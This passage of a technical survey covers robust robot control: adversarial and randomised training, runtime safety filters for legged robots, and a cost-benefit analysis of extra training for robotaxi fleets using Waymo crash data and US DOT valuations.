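The value of α also controls how much ordinary performance the policy gives up for safety. As a rough rule, the policy switches to a safer action only if the worst-case gain exceeds α / (1 − α) times the nominal loss. With α = 0, any gain is enough, no matter how large the loss. With α = 0.6, the gain must be more than 1.5 times the loss. In the two-gait example, the slow gait gives up 40 in nominal return to gain 30 in the worst case, so the robot would keep the fast gait at that setting.

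Nobody knows the best achievable returns for a realistic robot, so the method trains networks to estimate them, using a slightly outdated copy of the policy as a stand-in for the best one. At each step, it checks 40 attack strengths to find the largest that keeps the estimated return above the minimum. It then draws a strength at random, usually below this limit, so that the networks also train on other strengths.

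The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah. They took a SAC policy that had trained for 20 million steps and trained it for another 30 million against the adversary. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Policies trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training with randomly chosen strengths gave broader robustness, but the policy trained with α = 0.6 had a higher return both with and without attacks. The test attacks were either random or calculated from the policy's gradients. A trained attacker, like the thousands that Andam and colleagues used, might do more damage.

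Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, restrain the adversary without estimating what the robot could still achieve. They measure performance as a cost, so lower is better, and train the adversary to increase the ratio

accumulated cost / accumulated squared disturbance.

The adversary gains from pushing harder only if the cost rises by a larger percentage than the squared disturbance. Pushing 10% harder raises the squared disturbance by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than 21%. The method, CoDRA, therefore needs no separate penalty on large disturbances and has no penalty strength to set. The controller is still trained only to lower its cost.

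Lee and Lee tested CoDRA on two simulated tasks in which a cart balances a pole, training each method 20 times for 100,000 steps. In the harder task, the pole has two links, and an episode ends if it falls. CoDRA's nominal cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost after ordinary training. Under a constant sideways force of 4, the pole fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and at least 54% with every other method in the main comparison. At a force of 6, stronger than any in CoDRA's training, the pole fell in 78% of episodes with CoDRA.

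Robust training therefore improved ordinary performance here. One likely reason is that every episode started with the pole almost upright, so a controller trained without disturbances got little training in recovering. Random pushes during training also helped, though less than CoDRA's adversary did.

On the easier, single-pole task, CoDRA's nominal cost was 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.59 for Pinto and colleagues' unrestrained adversary. At a force of 6, ordinary training again did slightly better. The differences between CoDRA and the best alternative were mostly within the variation between training runs, but the results give no reason to use an adversary on a task that ordinary training already handles. Lee and Lee tested with fixed forces and changed masses, not with a trained attacker, so the results do not show CoDRA's worst-case performance.

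### Walking robots and randomised physics

Developers of walking robots often use domain randomization. They simulate thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor and give each one different physical properties. In Chen and colleagues' tests, domain randomization did best against changed dynamics among the alternatives that need less computation than a learned adversary.

Parallel simulation has made the basic training fast. *MorFiC* (2026) trained policies for four-legged robots in 4,096 parallel environments. Each policy trained for 400 million steps in about two hours on a laptop with an RTX 4090 graphics processor. That is about 55,000 steps per second, more than a hundred times the speed of Andam and colleagues' PPO runs on HalfCheetah.

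Engineers still have to choose the ranges. *MorFiC* varied the ground's friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and pushed the robot every 15 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second. *KiRAS* (2026), which also trained four-legged robots, used the same friction range but much weaker pushes, up to 0.1 metres per second every 5 seconds. It also varied the robot's load, its centre of mass and the delay before each command took effect. These ranges act as a threat model, and a policy trained with the weaker pushes may not have been trained on hard ones.

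A curriculum can make it easier for a robot to learn to withstand strong pushes. *PA-LOCO* (2024) trained 4,096 simulated four-legged robots under random external forces and gradually increased the disturbance. QARL's schedule has a similar purpose, but *PA-LOCO* doesn't need to train an adversary to choose where to push because its forces are random.

Randomisation can also make training harder. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning-Based Locomotion for Resource-Constrained Quadrupeds with Exteroceptive Sensing* (2025), a policy trained with less randomisation learned faster and reached a higher final reward, which the researchers had expected because the task was easier. If each policy earned its reward under its own training conditions, the higher reward does not show that this policy would walk better than the other on the same ground.

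A policy may also handle only the properties that varied in training. On the single-pole task, Lee and Lee found that randomising the masses gave the lowest cost in the worst combination of masses, 11.78 compared with 19.40 for ordinary training. But under the strongest push, this policy had the highest cost of all the methods, 53.59 compared with 28.76 for ordinary training. On the two-link task, training with random pushes did almost as well as CoDRA when the masses changed, with no statistically significant difference. Under a push of 2, its cost was four times as high.

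*Keep on Going* (2025) compares the two approaches more directly on humanoid robots, giving domain randomization and a learned attacker the same kinds of perturbation and the same limits. Random perturbations considerably lowered the success rate of policies without adversarial training but did not affect the adversarially trained ones. The adversarially trained whole-body controller also followed its target movements more accurately, the opposite of the loss that Lechner and colleagues (2021) found. Equal limits on the perturbations do not mean equal computation, however, because the attacker also has to be trained.

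To find out whether a learned adversary is worth using on a real walking robot, researchers would need to train two policies for the same number of hours, one with random disturbances and one with an adversary, then run both on the same robot and measure ordinary walking speed and energy use as well as falls. Lechner and colleagues' hardware tests cannot replace this comparison because their robot had wheels and learned from labelled examples.

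### A tenfold increase from fifteen minutes

If a team can train a walking policy in fifteen minutes, a method that takes ten times as long would finish in two and a half hours, which is hardly an obstacle if it prevents even one fall that breaks the robot. A tenfold increase from *MorFiC*'s two hours would mean 20 hours, still less than a day. In Andam and colleagues' timings, even the slowest robust method took only about four times as long as PPO.

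Teams rarely train only once, though. If a team needs 100 runs to adjust the reward and the randomisation, these would take 25 hours on one machine with random disturbances, at fifteen minutes per run, and more than ten days with the adversary, at two and a half hours per run. The team could instead make 90 runs with random disturbances and add the adversary only in the last ten, which would take about 48 hours in total. However, settings chosen without the adversary may not suit training with it.

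The team could also use the two and a half hours to train ten ordinary policies with different ranges of friction, load and pushes, and keep the best. A fair test of the adversary would compare it with the best of those ten, not with a single fifteen-minute run.

Faster simulators shorten the extra training but do not reduce any loss of nominal performance. If adversarial training lowers a delivery robot's speed by 10%, every delivery takes about 11% longer throughout the robot's service life, however long the training took.

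## Spending computation while the machine runs

Robust training uses extra computation before the robot goes into service. The robot can also run a program that checks for danger while it moves. This check has to run on the robot's own computer and finish before each action is due.

### Training hours and control deadlines

Training has no hard deadline, and every robot of the same design can use the result. If a 20-hour run like GRAD's serves 10,000 robots, it takes about seven seconds of training per robot. But run-time calculations depend on where a robot is and how it is moving at that moment, so each robot needs enough computing power to do its own.

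A controller that acts 50 times a second (50 Hz) has 20 milliseconds for each step. A car at 30 metres per second travels 0.6 metres in that time. If a calculation takes 200 milliseconds, the car moves 6 metres before the answer arrives. A remote server might calculate faster, but the connection adds delay and can fail.

On-board computers are usually slower than desktop machines because they have less power and cooling. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) ran the same safety calculations on a desktop graphics card and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for robots. The calculations took 2.7 to 3.5 times as long on the Thor.

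### One decision of a safety filter

A safety filter sits between an ordinary controller, called the task policy, and the motors. The task policy acts until a monitor predicts that the worst permitted disturbance could lead to failure. A fallback policy then takes over and tries only to keep the robot safe, for example by bracing or braking.

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, built such a filter for four-legged robots. The robot fails if anything other than a foot touches the ground, and the adversary may apply up to 50 newtons to the torso. Each decision has four steps:

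1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. A simulator starts from the robot's current state and carries out that action while a learned adversary pushes the simulated robot.
3. The fallback policy controls the simulated robot from then on, and the adversary keeps pushing.
4. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without failing first, the real robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

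The filter requires a stable stance because a robot that is about to fall may still be upright when a short simulation ends. In simulated tests, a filter that checked only for falls became less safe as its simulations got shorter, and eventually did worse than no filter. The filter that required a stable stance had no failures even with ten-step simulations, although it intervened more often. On a slow computer, this filter can therefore use shorter simulations without becoming less safe, though the robot will make somewhat less progress on its task.

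If a simulation takes longer than one control step, the filter has to decide several steps in advance. Suppose each control step lasts 20 milliseconds and the simulation takes 100. The simulation that starts at step 0 determines which controller runs during steps 5 to 9, and the one that starts at step 5 determines which runs during steps 10 to 14. The filter therefore cannot respond to a push just after step 0 until step 10, almost 200 milliseconds later.

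### Why exact prediction becomes unaffordable

Nguyen and colleagues' filter tests one learned adversary. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead calculates, for every state, whether any permitted disturbance could force a failure. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values meaning failure. If the controller chooses u, the disturbance chooses d and the next state is f(x, u, d), then the smallest margin the controller can guarantee from x onwards is

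V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

If the robot starts in a state where V is at least zero, it can stay safe. A computer solves the equation by choosing points along the range of each state variable and updating V at every combination of these points until the values settle.

A grid with 100 points per dimension has a million cells in three dimensions, 100 million in four and a trillion in six. The six-dimensional grid needs 4 terabytes at four bytes per cell, but Weekly and Bayen's desktop card has 20 gigabytes of memory. Nguyen and colleagues put the practical limit at five or six state variables. Their robots have 36, so even two points per dimension would give 69 billion cells.

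Engineers have usually computed the grid in advance and stored it on the robot, but it becomes outdated if the road turns icy. Weekly and Bayen made the calculation fast enough to repeat during driving or flight for problems with up to four dimensions. The table gives the time for one complete calculation.

| Problem | Points per dimension | Desktop card | Jetson AGX Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional pursuit | 51 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
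| Three-dimensional pursuit | 101 | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Four-dimensional pursuit | 31 | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| Four-dimensional pursuit | 51 | 222 ms | not reported |

A simple model of a car has four variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. With 31 points covering 60 metres of road, the points are 2 metres apart, which is too coarse for passing a parked car. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At the speed of the last calculation in the table, a trillion cells would take about nine hours, even if they fitted in memory. Weekly and Bayen demonstrated the method by assigning simulated drones to wildfires. They left testing it as a safety filter under changing disturbances to future work.

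Min-max predictive control avoids the grid by planning only from the robot's current state. At every control step, the controller searches for the plan with the best worst-case outcome over a short horizon, carries out the first action and plans again. The plan must include a reaction to each possible disturbance, so it branches at every step. With four possible pushes per step, a 15-step plan has 4¹⁵ branches, more than a billion, although it covers only 0.3 seconds at 50 Hz.

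A planner can avoid the branches by using one fixed sequence of actions for all disturbances. But it then assumes that the robot never reacts to a push, so it may find no safe plan even when one exists.

Practical predictive filters simulate only some of the possible futures, and even that can be slow. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses one to stop a four-legged robot from stepping on objects such as phones and cables. The filter looks about 150 physics steps ahead and updates its plan three times a second on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The walking policy keeps running at 50 Hz between updates, so slow planning does not make the robot lose its balance, but the robot may be following a plan that is a third of a second old.

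### Two learned players instead of a grid

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) replaces the grid with neural networks. It trains a fallback policy and a disturbance policy against each other in simulation. A third network, the critic, learns to predict the smallest future safety margin, the quantity V that the grid would store.

Because the networks are only approximations, the ISAACS filter also simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. It then calculates a region around this path that contains every position the permitted disturbances could push the robot to. The robot may carry out the action only if the whole region is free of collisions. The region also includes positions the robot could never reach. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the filter intervened five times as often as one based on an exact grid.

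The gameplay filter replaces the region with a single simulated contest against the learned disturbance policy. This makes the filter fast enough for a robot with 36 state variables, but it loses the guarantee. If a push other than the simulated one would make the robot fall, the filter may allow an unsafe action.

The more ways there are to disturb a robot, the less likely training with random pushes is to include the worst one. Nguyen and colleagues compared fallback policies by pulling a real robot from four directions. The policy trained with random disturbances withstood at most 43 to 72 newtons, depending on the direction, while the policy trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 newtons in every direction. A controller that held a fixed pose withstood at least 140 newtons, so the learned fallback was not the strongest option for a robot that could stand still.

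Newer filters reduce the need for a hand-built simulator. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) trains a filter and its adversary inside a world model, a network trained to predict what happens next. Each simulated episode ends when the prediction moves too far from the training data. *FAITH* (2026) needs neither a model of the robot's dynamics nor an optimisation at run time, because a network directly produces the corrected action. If it finds no acceptable action, the network favours the action with the least predicted harm.

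### What MAGICS proves

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is meant to keep this kind of training from cycling. It treats ISAACS's three networks as players in a Stackelberg game, where the critic commits first, the fallback policy second and the disturbance policy last. The critic's updates take into account how the other two will respond. The disturbance policy learns fastest and the critic slowest.

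Wang and colleagues prove that if training starts close enough to a local equilibrium, it converges to that equilibrium with probability one. At a local equilibrium, no small change to the disturbance policy's weights does more harm, and no small change to the fallback policy's weights improves its result once the disturbance policy has responded. The theorem does not show that training from random weights will get close enough, and it does not rule out a very different disturbance that makes the robot fall. Exploitability can therefore be high when training converges.

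Like RRL-Stack, MAGICS needs second derivatives. With SAC as the base algorithm, they increased the computation per gradient step by a factor of about 10.5, or 1.8 with an approximation. The proof assumes that errors in the gradients average out to zero, which may not hold for the approximation.

The comparison on a real robot matched MAGICS and ISAACS on training steps, at 1.5 million each, rather than on computing time, which the paper does not report. Both learned in simulation to resist pulls of up to 50 newtons. When a person pulled on the robot, the MAGICS policy kept it upright for the whole 25-second test, with forces peaking above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS policy failed at a lower peak force. Wang and colleagues do not say how many times they repeated the test, so the result is weak evidence of a difference in failure rates.

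### Falls on real robots and under a trained attack

Nguyen and colleagues tested the gameplay filter more extensively on a Spirit S40, a four-legged robot. They compared it with the task policy alone and with a simpler filter that runs no simulation and intervenes whenever the critic's rating is low. People pulled the robot on flat ground, and it also had to cross rough terrain not included in its training.

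| Controller | Runs without a fall, pulling | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, rough terrain | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 | 16.4 s |
| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 | 33.5 s |
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 | 41.2 s |

The gameplay filter clearly helped, but three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7% to 65%. The forces also varied between runs. On a second robot, a Unitree Go2, the filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs, and the manufacturer's walking controller did so in seven. All the falls with the filter involved forces of at least twice the 50-newton limit.

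The researchers then trained new attackers in simulation against four controllers: the gameplay filter, the critic filter, the fallback policy and the task policy. With random disturbances, the gameplay filter avoided failure in 84% to 89% of episodes. Against the attacker trained to defeat it, the rate fell to 3%. That attacker was also the most damaging to the critic filter, which survived 10% of episodes, and to the fallback policy alone, which survived 17%. The gameplay filter, which did best on the real S40, therefore had the worst result under attack, although a longer search might have found stronger attacks on the other two.

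Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the filter should not be in sole charge of a system where a catastrophic failure would be unacceptable.

### A filter or a more robust policy

A filter can leave the task policy unchanged when there is no danger, whereas a robust policy may perform somewhat worse even in ordinary conditions. In the S40 tests, the gameplay filter intervened in 17% of time steps during pulling and 19% on rough terrain. Even so, among successful runs, crossing the rough terrain took two and a half times as long with the filter as with the task policy alone.

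A filter that only avoids failure can also prevent the robot from doing its job. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 controlled at 50 Hz had to jump a 25 cm gap, and such a filter rarely let it cross. The paper's filter also checks that the robot can still land safely on the far side, and it succeeded much more often in simulation. Switching suddenly to the fallback policy can also be disruptive. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes alternatives that change the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

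Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested whether engineers can add a filter to a finished policy. They used MAGICS to train a filter for a Go2 robot playing a game in which an attacker tries to get past a defender. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter searches for a safe action close to the one the task policy proposes, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The search has a fixed number of steps, which keeps the filter's running time predictable. The filter and task policy run together at 50 Hz on a Jetson Nano, a small on-board computer.

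Adding the filter to policies trained without it lowered the win rates of three of the four in the simulated attack-and-defence game. One policy's win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, with almost no change in safety. A policy trained with the filter won 77.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 87.9%. It also played ten real trials in each role against a person, avoiding violations in eight as attacker and nine as defender. The safest alternative attacker avoided them in six. One alternative had no violations as defender, but it never stopped the human attacker.

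Wu and colleagues also prove that a perfect filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one, does not make an equilibrium policy exploitable by opponents who also play safely, but no learned filter is perfect. In a symmetric version of the game, the strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points against their policy and by 54 to 75 points against the alternatives. The opponents came from a fixed pool and had not trained specifically to beat their policy, so the 11 points are a lower bound on how exploitable it is.

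A filter also adds ways to fail. It may miss a deadline, start its prediction from a wrong position estimate, use a wrong disturbance model or take over when there is no danger. If the filter and a robust policy were trained in the same simulator against the same kinds of push, they may also fail together. Suppose the policy gets into danger on 1% of trips and the filter missed 10% of failures in separate tests. Multiplying these rates gives a failure on 0.1% of trips, but the real rate could be several times higher if the situations where the policy gets into danger are also the hardest for the filter. Engineers therefore need to test the two together.

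## When extra training is worth its price

Longer training, tests against thousands of attackers and run-time filters all cost money, and each may prevent some failures. The usual argument for paying is that computing is cheap compared with crashes, and for a large fleet of cars this is true of most of the training runs described so far. It is harder to determine whether the new controller is safer and whether it makes the cars slower.

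### The break-even inequality

Extra training is worth its price if

N × Δp × L > C_compute + C_evaluation + C_delay + C_performance.

N is the number of exposures, such as miles or trips, that the controller will handle before a newer one replaces it. Δp is how much the extra training lowers the probability of failure per exposure. L is the loss from one failure.

On the right-hand side, C_compute covers every training run, including discarded ones. C_evaluation is the cost of testing whether the new controller is better. C_delay is what people lose while they wait for the new controller. C_performance is the cost of slower or less capable operation in ordinary conditions, summed over all N exposures.

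Dividing the total cost by N × L gives the break-even fall, the smallest Δp at which the training pays for itself. A fleet ten times as large needs only a tenth of the fall to cover the same computing bill. A larger fleet does not reduce the fall needed to offset lost performance, because every additional car is slower too.

Δp refers to the conditions in which the machine is used. If training halves failures under an attack that nobody carries out, Δp is zero.

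### Turning the inequality into a stopping level

An engineer can apply the same test to each training round and run another round while its expected saving exceeds its cost. The right δ is the exploitability at which the expected saving no longer exceeds the cost.

Suppose each one-point drop in exploitability (δ) saves $100 in expected failures, and each round of training costs $2,000 and halves exploitability. Going from 200 to 100 saves $10,000, going from 100 to 50 saves $5,000, and going from 50 to 25 saves $2,500. The next round would save only $1,250, so the engineer should stop at δ = 25. With ten times as many robots, each point saves $1,000, so three more rounds save more than they cost and bring δ down to about 3. Because each round saves half as much as the one before, even a much larger fleet justifies only a few more rounds.

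The saving per point is the weak part of this calculation, because δ limits the crash rate only under the worst permitted disturbance. In the earlier example where a crash earned −900, lowering δ by one point lowered that limit by 0.1 percentage points. If such a disturbance occurs on one trip in 10,000, and the actual crash rate under it falls as much as the limit does, the average crash risk per trip falls by about one in 10 million.

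The rule can also stop training too early, because a round that brings no gain may come just before one that does, as happened in KataGo's training. An engineer can guard against this by comparing the total expected saving from the next several rounds with their total cost.

### The loss from one failure

Regulators put a figure on L using the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. This value reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

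Most failures do not kill anyone. In guidance for grant applicants, the US Department of Transportation (2024) gives these values in 2023 dollars:

| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| Fatal crash | $14,806,000 |
| Incapacitating injury, per person | $1,254,700 |
| Average injury crash | $329,500 |
| Crash with property damage only | $9,500 |

The department has since raised the value of a statistical life by about 8%, so these figures are slightly low.

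They measure the loss to society. A company calculating its own loss would add lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, and might leave out any harm it did not have to pay for. So a training run can be worth its price to the public but not to the company, or the reverse.

### Prices, mileage and crashes in 2026

Renting an H100, a widely used data-centre graphics processor, on a one-year contract cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Without a contract, prices range from about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists prepaid blocks from Amazon at $5.97 an hour. Narahari writes for a company that rents out these processors, but even the highest price would not change the conclusions for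 the small runs below.

The best public data on driverless cars come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The city totals Waymo published three months earlier add up to 220.6 million, so its cars drove about 50.7 million miles in the second quarter, a rate of roughly 200 million a year.

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles in which someone was seriously injured or killed, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published percentages imply only three such Waymo crashes in all, or about 2.2 a year at the present pace. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

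Waymo made these comparisons itself. Quartz (2026) notes that the research has been peer reviewed, but that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, although the rate was higher in Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). Police-reportable crashes include many minor ones, so the 68% does not contradict Waymo's figures for injuries.

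### Three cases

None of these sources contains a break-even figure for robust training. The results below are calculated from their numbers and from assumed values, which are labelled. The first results include only computing costs and a single year of use.

The first case is a 40-GPU-hour training run for a fleet the size of Waymo's. That is as long as GRAD's longest runs, and it costs $136 at $3.39 per GPU-hour. Each serious crash counts as one incapacitating injury, which understates the loss when someone dies.

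The second is the same run for one laboratory arm behind a barrier, with no people near it. The arm performs 25,000 tasks a year and currently fails once every two years. Each failure costs $5,000 in repairs and lost work.

The third is a production-scale run of a million GPU-hours for the same fleet, which would occupy 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks and cost $2.35 million at the one-year contract price. GIGAFLOW's entire driving policy cost less than $8,000 to train, so a run this large would make sense only for a much bigger network, such as one that drives from camera images.

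| | Fleet, 40 GPU-hours | Laboratory arm, 40 GPU-hours | Fleet, 1 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost (arithmetic) | $136 | $136 | $2.35 million |
| Exposures in a year | 200 million miles | 25,000 tasks (assumed) | 200 million miles |
| Loss per failure | $1,254,700 | $5,000 (assumed) | $1,254,700 |
| Failures the run must prevent in a year (arithmetic) | 0.0001 | 0.027 | 1.9 |
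| Break-even fall in failure probability (arithmetic) | 5.4 × 10⁻¹³ per mile | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per task | 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ per mile |
| As a share of current failures (arithmetic) | 0.005% | 5% | 85% |

The small run pays for itself on the fleet if it prevents one serious crash in about 9,000 years of operation, so computing cost is no reason to skip it. To pay for itself on the arm, it has to prevent one failure in 37 years, which is plausible but not certain.

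The production-scale run would have to prevent 85% of the fleet's serious crashes within a year. If milder injuries count too, it would have to prevent 5% of all injury crashes. At 0.67 per million miles, the fleet has about 134 injury crashes a year, which cost about $44 million at the department's average value. That average probably overstates the loss, since only about one in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes was serious. A fleet ten times as large would need to prevent 8.5% of its serious crashes, or 0.5% of all its injury crashes.

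### When the computing bill is the smallest term

If a team tries 100 combinations of settings, the cost rises from $136 to $13,560. To recover that cost, the fleet would need to prevent 0.5% of its serious crashes, which is still a modest target. The arm would need to prevent 2.7 failures a year, but it fails only once every two years, so the search could never pay for itself on that arm alone. A manufacturer with 1,000 identical arms could spread the cost and would need to prevent only 0.5% of their failures.

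Staff time is also expensive compared with a small run. At an assumed $100 an hour, less than an hour and a half of an engineer's time costs as much as the 40 GPU-hours.

Testing in simulation costs about as much as the training run. Andam and colleagues' evaluation took about 1,400 CPU-hours per defence, so comparing an old controller with a new one would take about 2,800 CPU-hours, or roughly $140 at an assumed five cents per CPU-hour.

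Lost performance can cost far more than any of these. In *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a presentation for grant applicants, the US Department of Transportation values an hour of travel at $21.80 per person. Suppose Waymo's cars average 15 miles an hour with one passenger, and a more cautious controller makes every trip take 1% longer. Passengers would lose about 133,000 hours a year, worth $2.9 million. That is more than the production-scale run costs, and slightly more than the yearly loss from all of the fleet's serious crashes at the value used above.

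The cautious controller would have to prevent about 7% of all injury crashes to justify that much extra travel time. CARRL's simulated car drove 15% more slowly than an ordinarily trained one, so a delay of 1% is not an extreme assumption. An engineer who compares only training hours with crashes will miss the extra travel time.

### Whether the failure rate really falls

Using the inequality requires a value for Δp, which hardly anyone can measure for serious crashes. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles. If a new controller halved the rate, the company would need to drive about 4 billion miles with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take 20 years per controller at the fleet's present pace. Driving those miles only as a test would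 cost $2.3 billion per controller, based on the US Department of Transportation's operating cost of 56 cents a mile.

Companies can track events that are more frequent than serious injuries. Airbags deployed in 0.29 crashes per million miles, about 26 times as often as anyone was seriously hurt, so a change in that rate would show up much sooner. This works only if training reduces serious injuries in the same proportion as airbag crashes. Simulated crashes can be counted even faster, but the controllers with the best simulated results have not been tested on the road.

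Better training also cannot prevent every crash. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. No driving policy would have prevented that, and money for extra training might have done more good in maintenance. Training can still help prevent crashes that aren't Waymo's fault, because a defensive driver avoids some crashes that other people would have caused.

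Even for cheap runs, engineers need to know Δp accurately, because a run could make the cars less safe. In the lane-keeping study, three of four adversarial methods generally did worse than ordinary training. If a $136 run had a 1% chance of preventing 0.5% of the fleet's serious crashes and a 99% chance of doing nothing, the expected gain would cover its cost. But if the new controller raised the rate of serious crashes by 1%, it would cost about $28,000 a year, 200 times the price of the run.

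The sign of Δp therefore matters far more than the cost of computing. A team with $10,000 to spend on a small controller for a large fleet will usually do better to train it a few times and spend the rest on testing than to spend everything on training.

The inequality also compares extra training only with doing nothing. Domain randomization, a lower speed limit near schools or more frequent tyre checks might prevent more crashes for the same money. An engineer has to compare these options with each other, not just check that each one satisfies the inequality.

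### The victims of a late release

If a new controller is safer than the current one, delaying its release leads to injuries that it would have prevented. The best-known estimate of this harm comes from the research organisation RAND. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves modelled American road deaths over several decades under different release policies. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios.

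In one scenario, consumers can buy automated cars in 2020, when the cars are only 10% safer than the average human driver. By 2035 the cars are about 90% safer, and 40 years after release they account for 80% of all miles driven. They save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

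Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in most of them it saved more in the short term too. The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster the more they drive on real roads. Under that assumption, releasing cars that are 10% safer today saves few lives directly but helps cars become 90% safer sooner.

Training in simulation weakens this link, because delaying a controller's release holds up its learning less if it can become safer without driving on the road. Extra training also causes a much shorter delay than the 20 years between the release dates RAND compared, since even the production-scale run takes about six weeks. That run delays only one company's next version, whereas RAND's scenarios delay the technology for everyone.

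The harm from a six-week training run depends on what it delays. If it delays an update to cars already in service, they keep using the old controller, and the public loses only six weeks of the improvement. If it delays the opening of a new service, people keep driving themselves. Suppose the service would cover a million miles a week and match Waymo's record. Over six weeks, human drivers would cause about 1.2 more serious crashes than the service would, a loss of around $1.5 million, comparable to the bill for the run. This assumes every robotaxi mile replaces a mile someone would have driven. Trips that replace a bus journey or a walk would not bring the same saving.

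Waymo similarly estimated that its whole fleet, driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

There are two serious replies to the case for early release. Kalra herself makes one, about public trust. She warned in the RAND article that a backlash after a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would. She thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

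L should include the cost of lost trust. Suppose a fatal crash that is clearly the controller's fault takes a fleet of Waymo's size off the road for a month. People would drive about 17 million miles themselves and have 3.3 more serious crashes than the fleet would have had, a loss of about $4.2 million. That raises the cost of the fatal crash by nearly 30%, and an industry-wide halt would raise it much further. The risk of losing trust is a reason to train longer before release, but it has to be weighed against the harm to people in crashes that an earlier release would have prevented.

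The other reply is that the gains and the risks may fall on different people. Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian does not choose to encounter a robotaxi. If a new controller prevented ten deaths among passengers and caused five among pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but the pedestrians would have good reason to object. Their objection is about who bears the risk, so adding up lives or dollars cannot answer it.

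So far the evidence does not point to such a trade. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected for human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with 65. These results come from a mature system, though, and are weak evidence about a car released when it is only 10% safer than a human driver. A company can check for the problem by calculating Δp separately for passengers and for people outside the car, and can treat a rise in either as a reason not to release.

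### Plain cost-benefit and gross disproportion

Under plain cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worth taking if its benefits exceed its costs. The US Department of Transportation's presentation gives the example of a railway crossing where seven people have died in ten years. In the example, separating the road from the track costs $50 million and prevents all such deaths, a benefit of $9.6 million a year. Discounted at 7% a year, and with a small saving in travel time added, benefits over ten years come to $57.3 million and costs to $40.8 million. The benefits are 1.4 times the costs, so the project is worth building.

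British safety law sets a stricter test for employers. In 1949, in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, the court held that they may refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, enforces this rule. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses it as a ratio: a measure can be considered not worth taking if

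costs / benefits > disproportion factor.

Plain cost-benefit analysis is the same test with a factor of 1. The courts have never fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. These factors may change, because HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

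The table divides the break-even fall for the production-scale run by the factor to show how much difference this makes. The calculation still includes only the computing cost and serious crashes.

| Disproportion factor | Serious crashes the run must prevent in a year (arithmetic) | Share of current serious crashes (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain cost-benefit) | 1.9 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 42% |
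| 10 | 0.2 | 8.5% |

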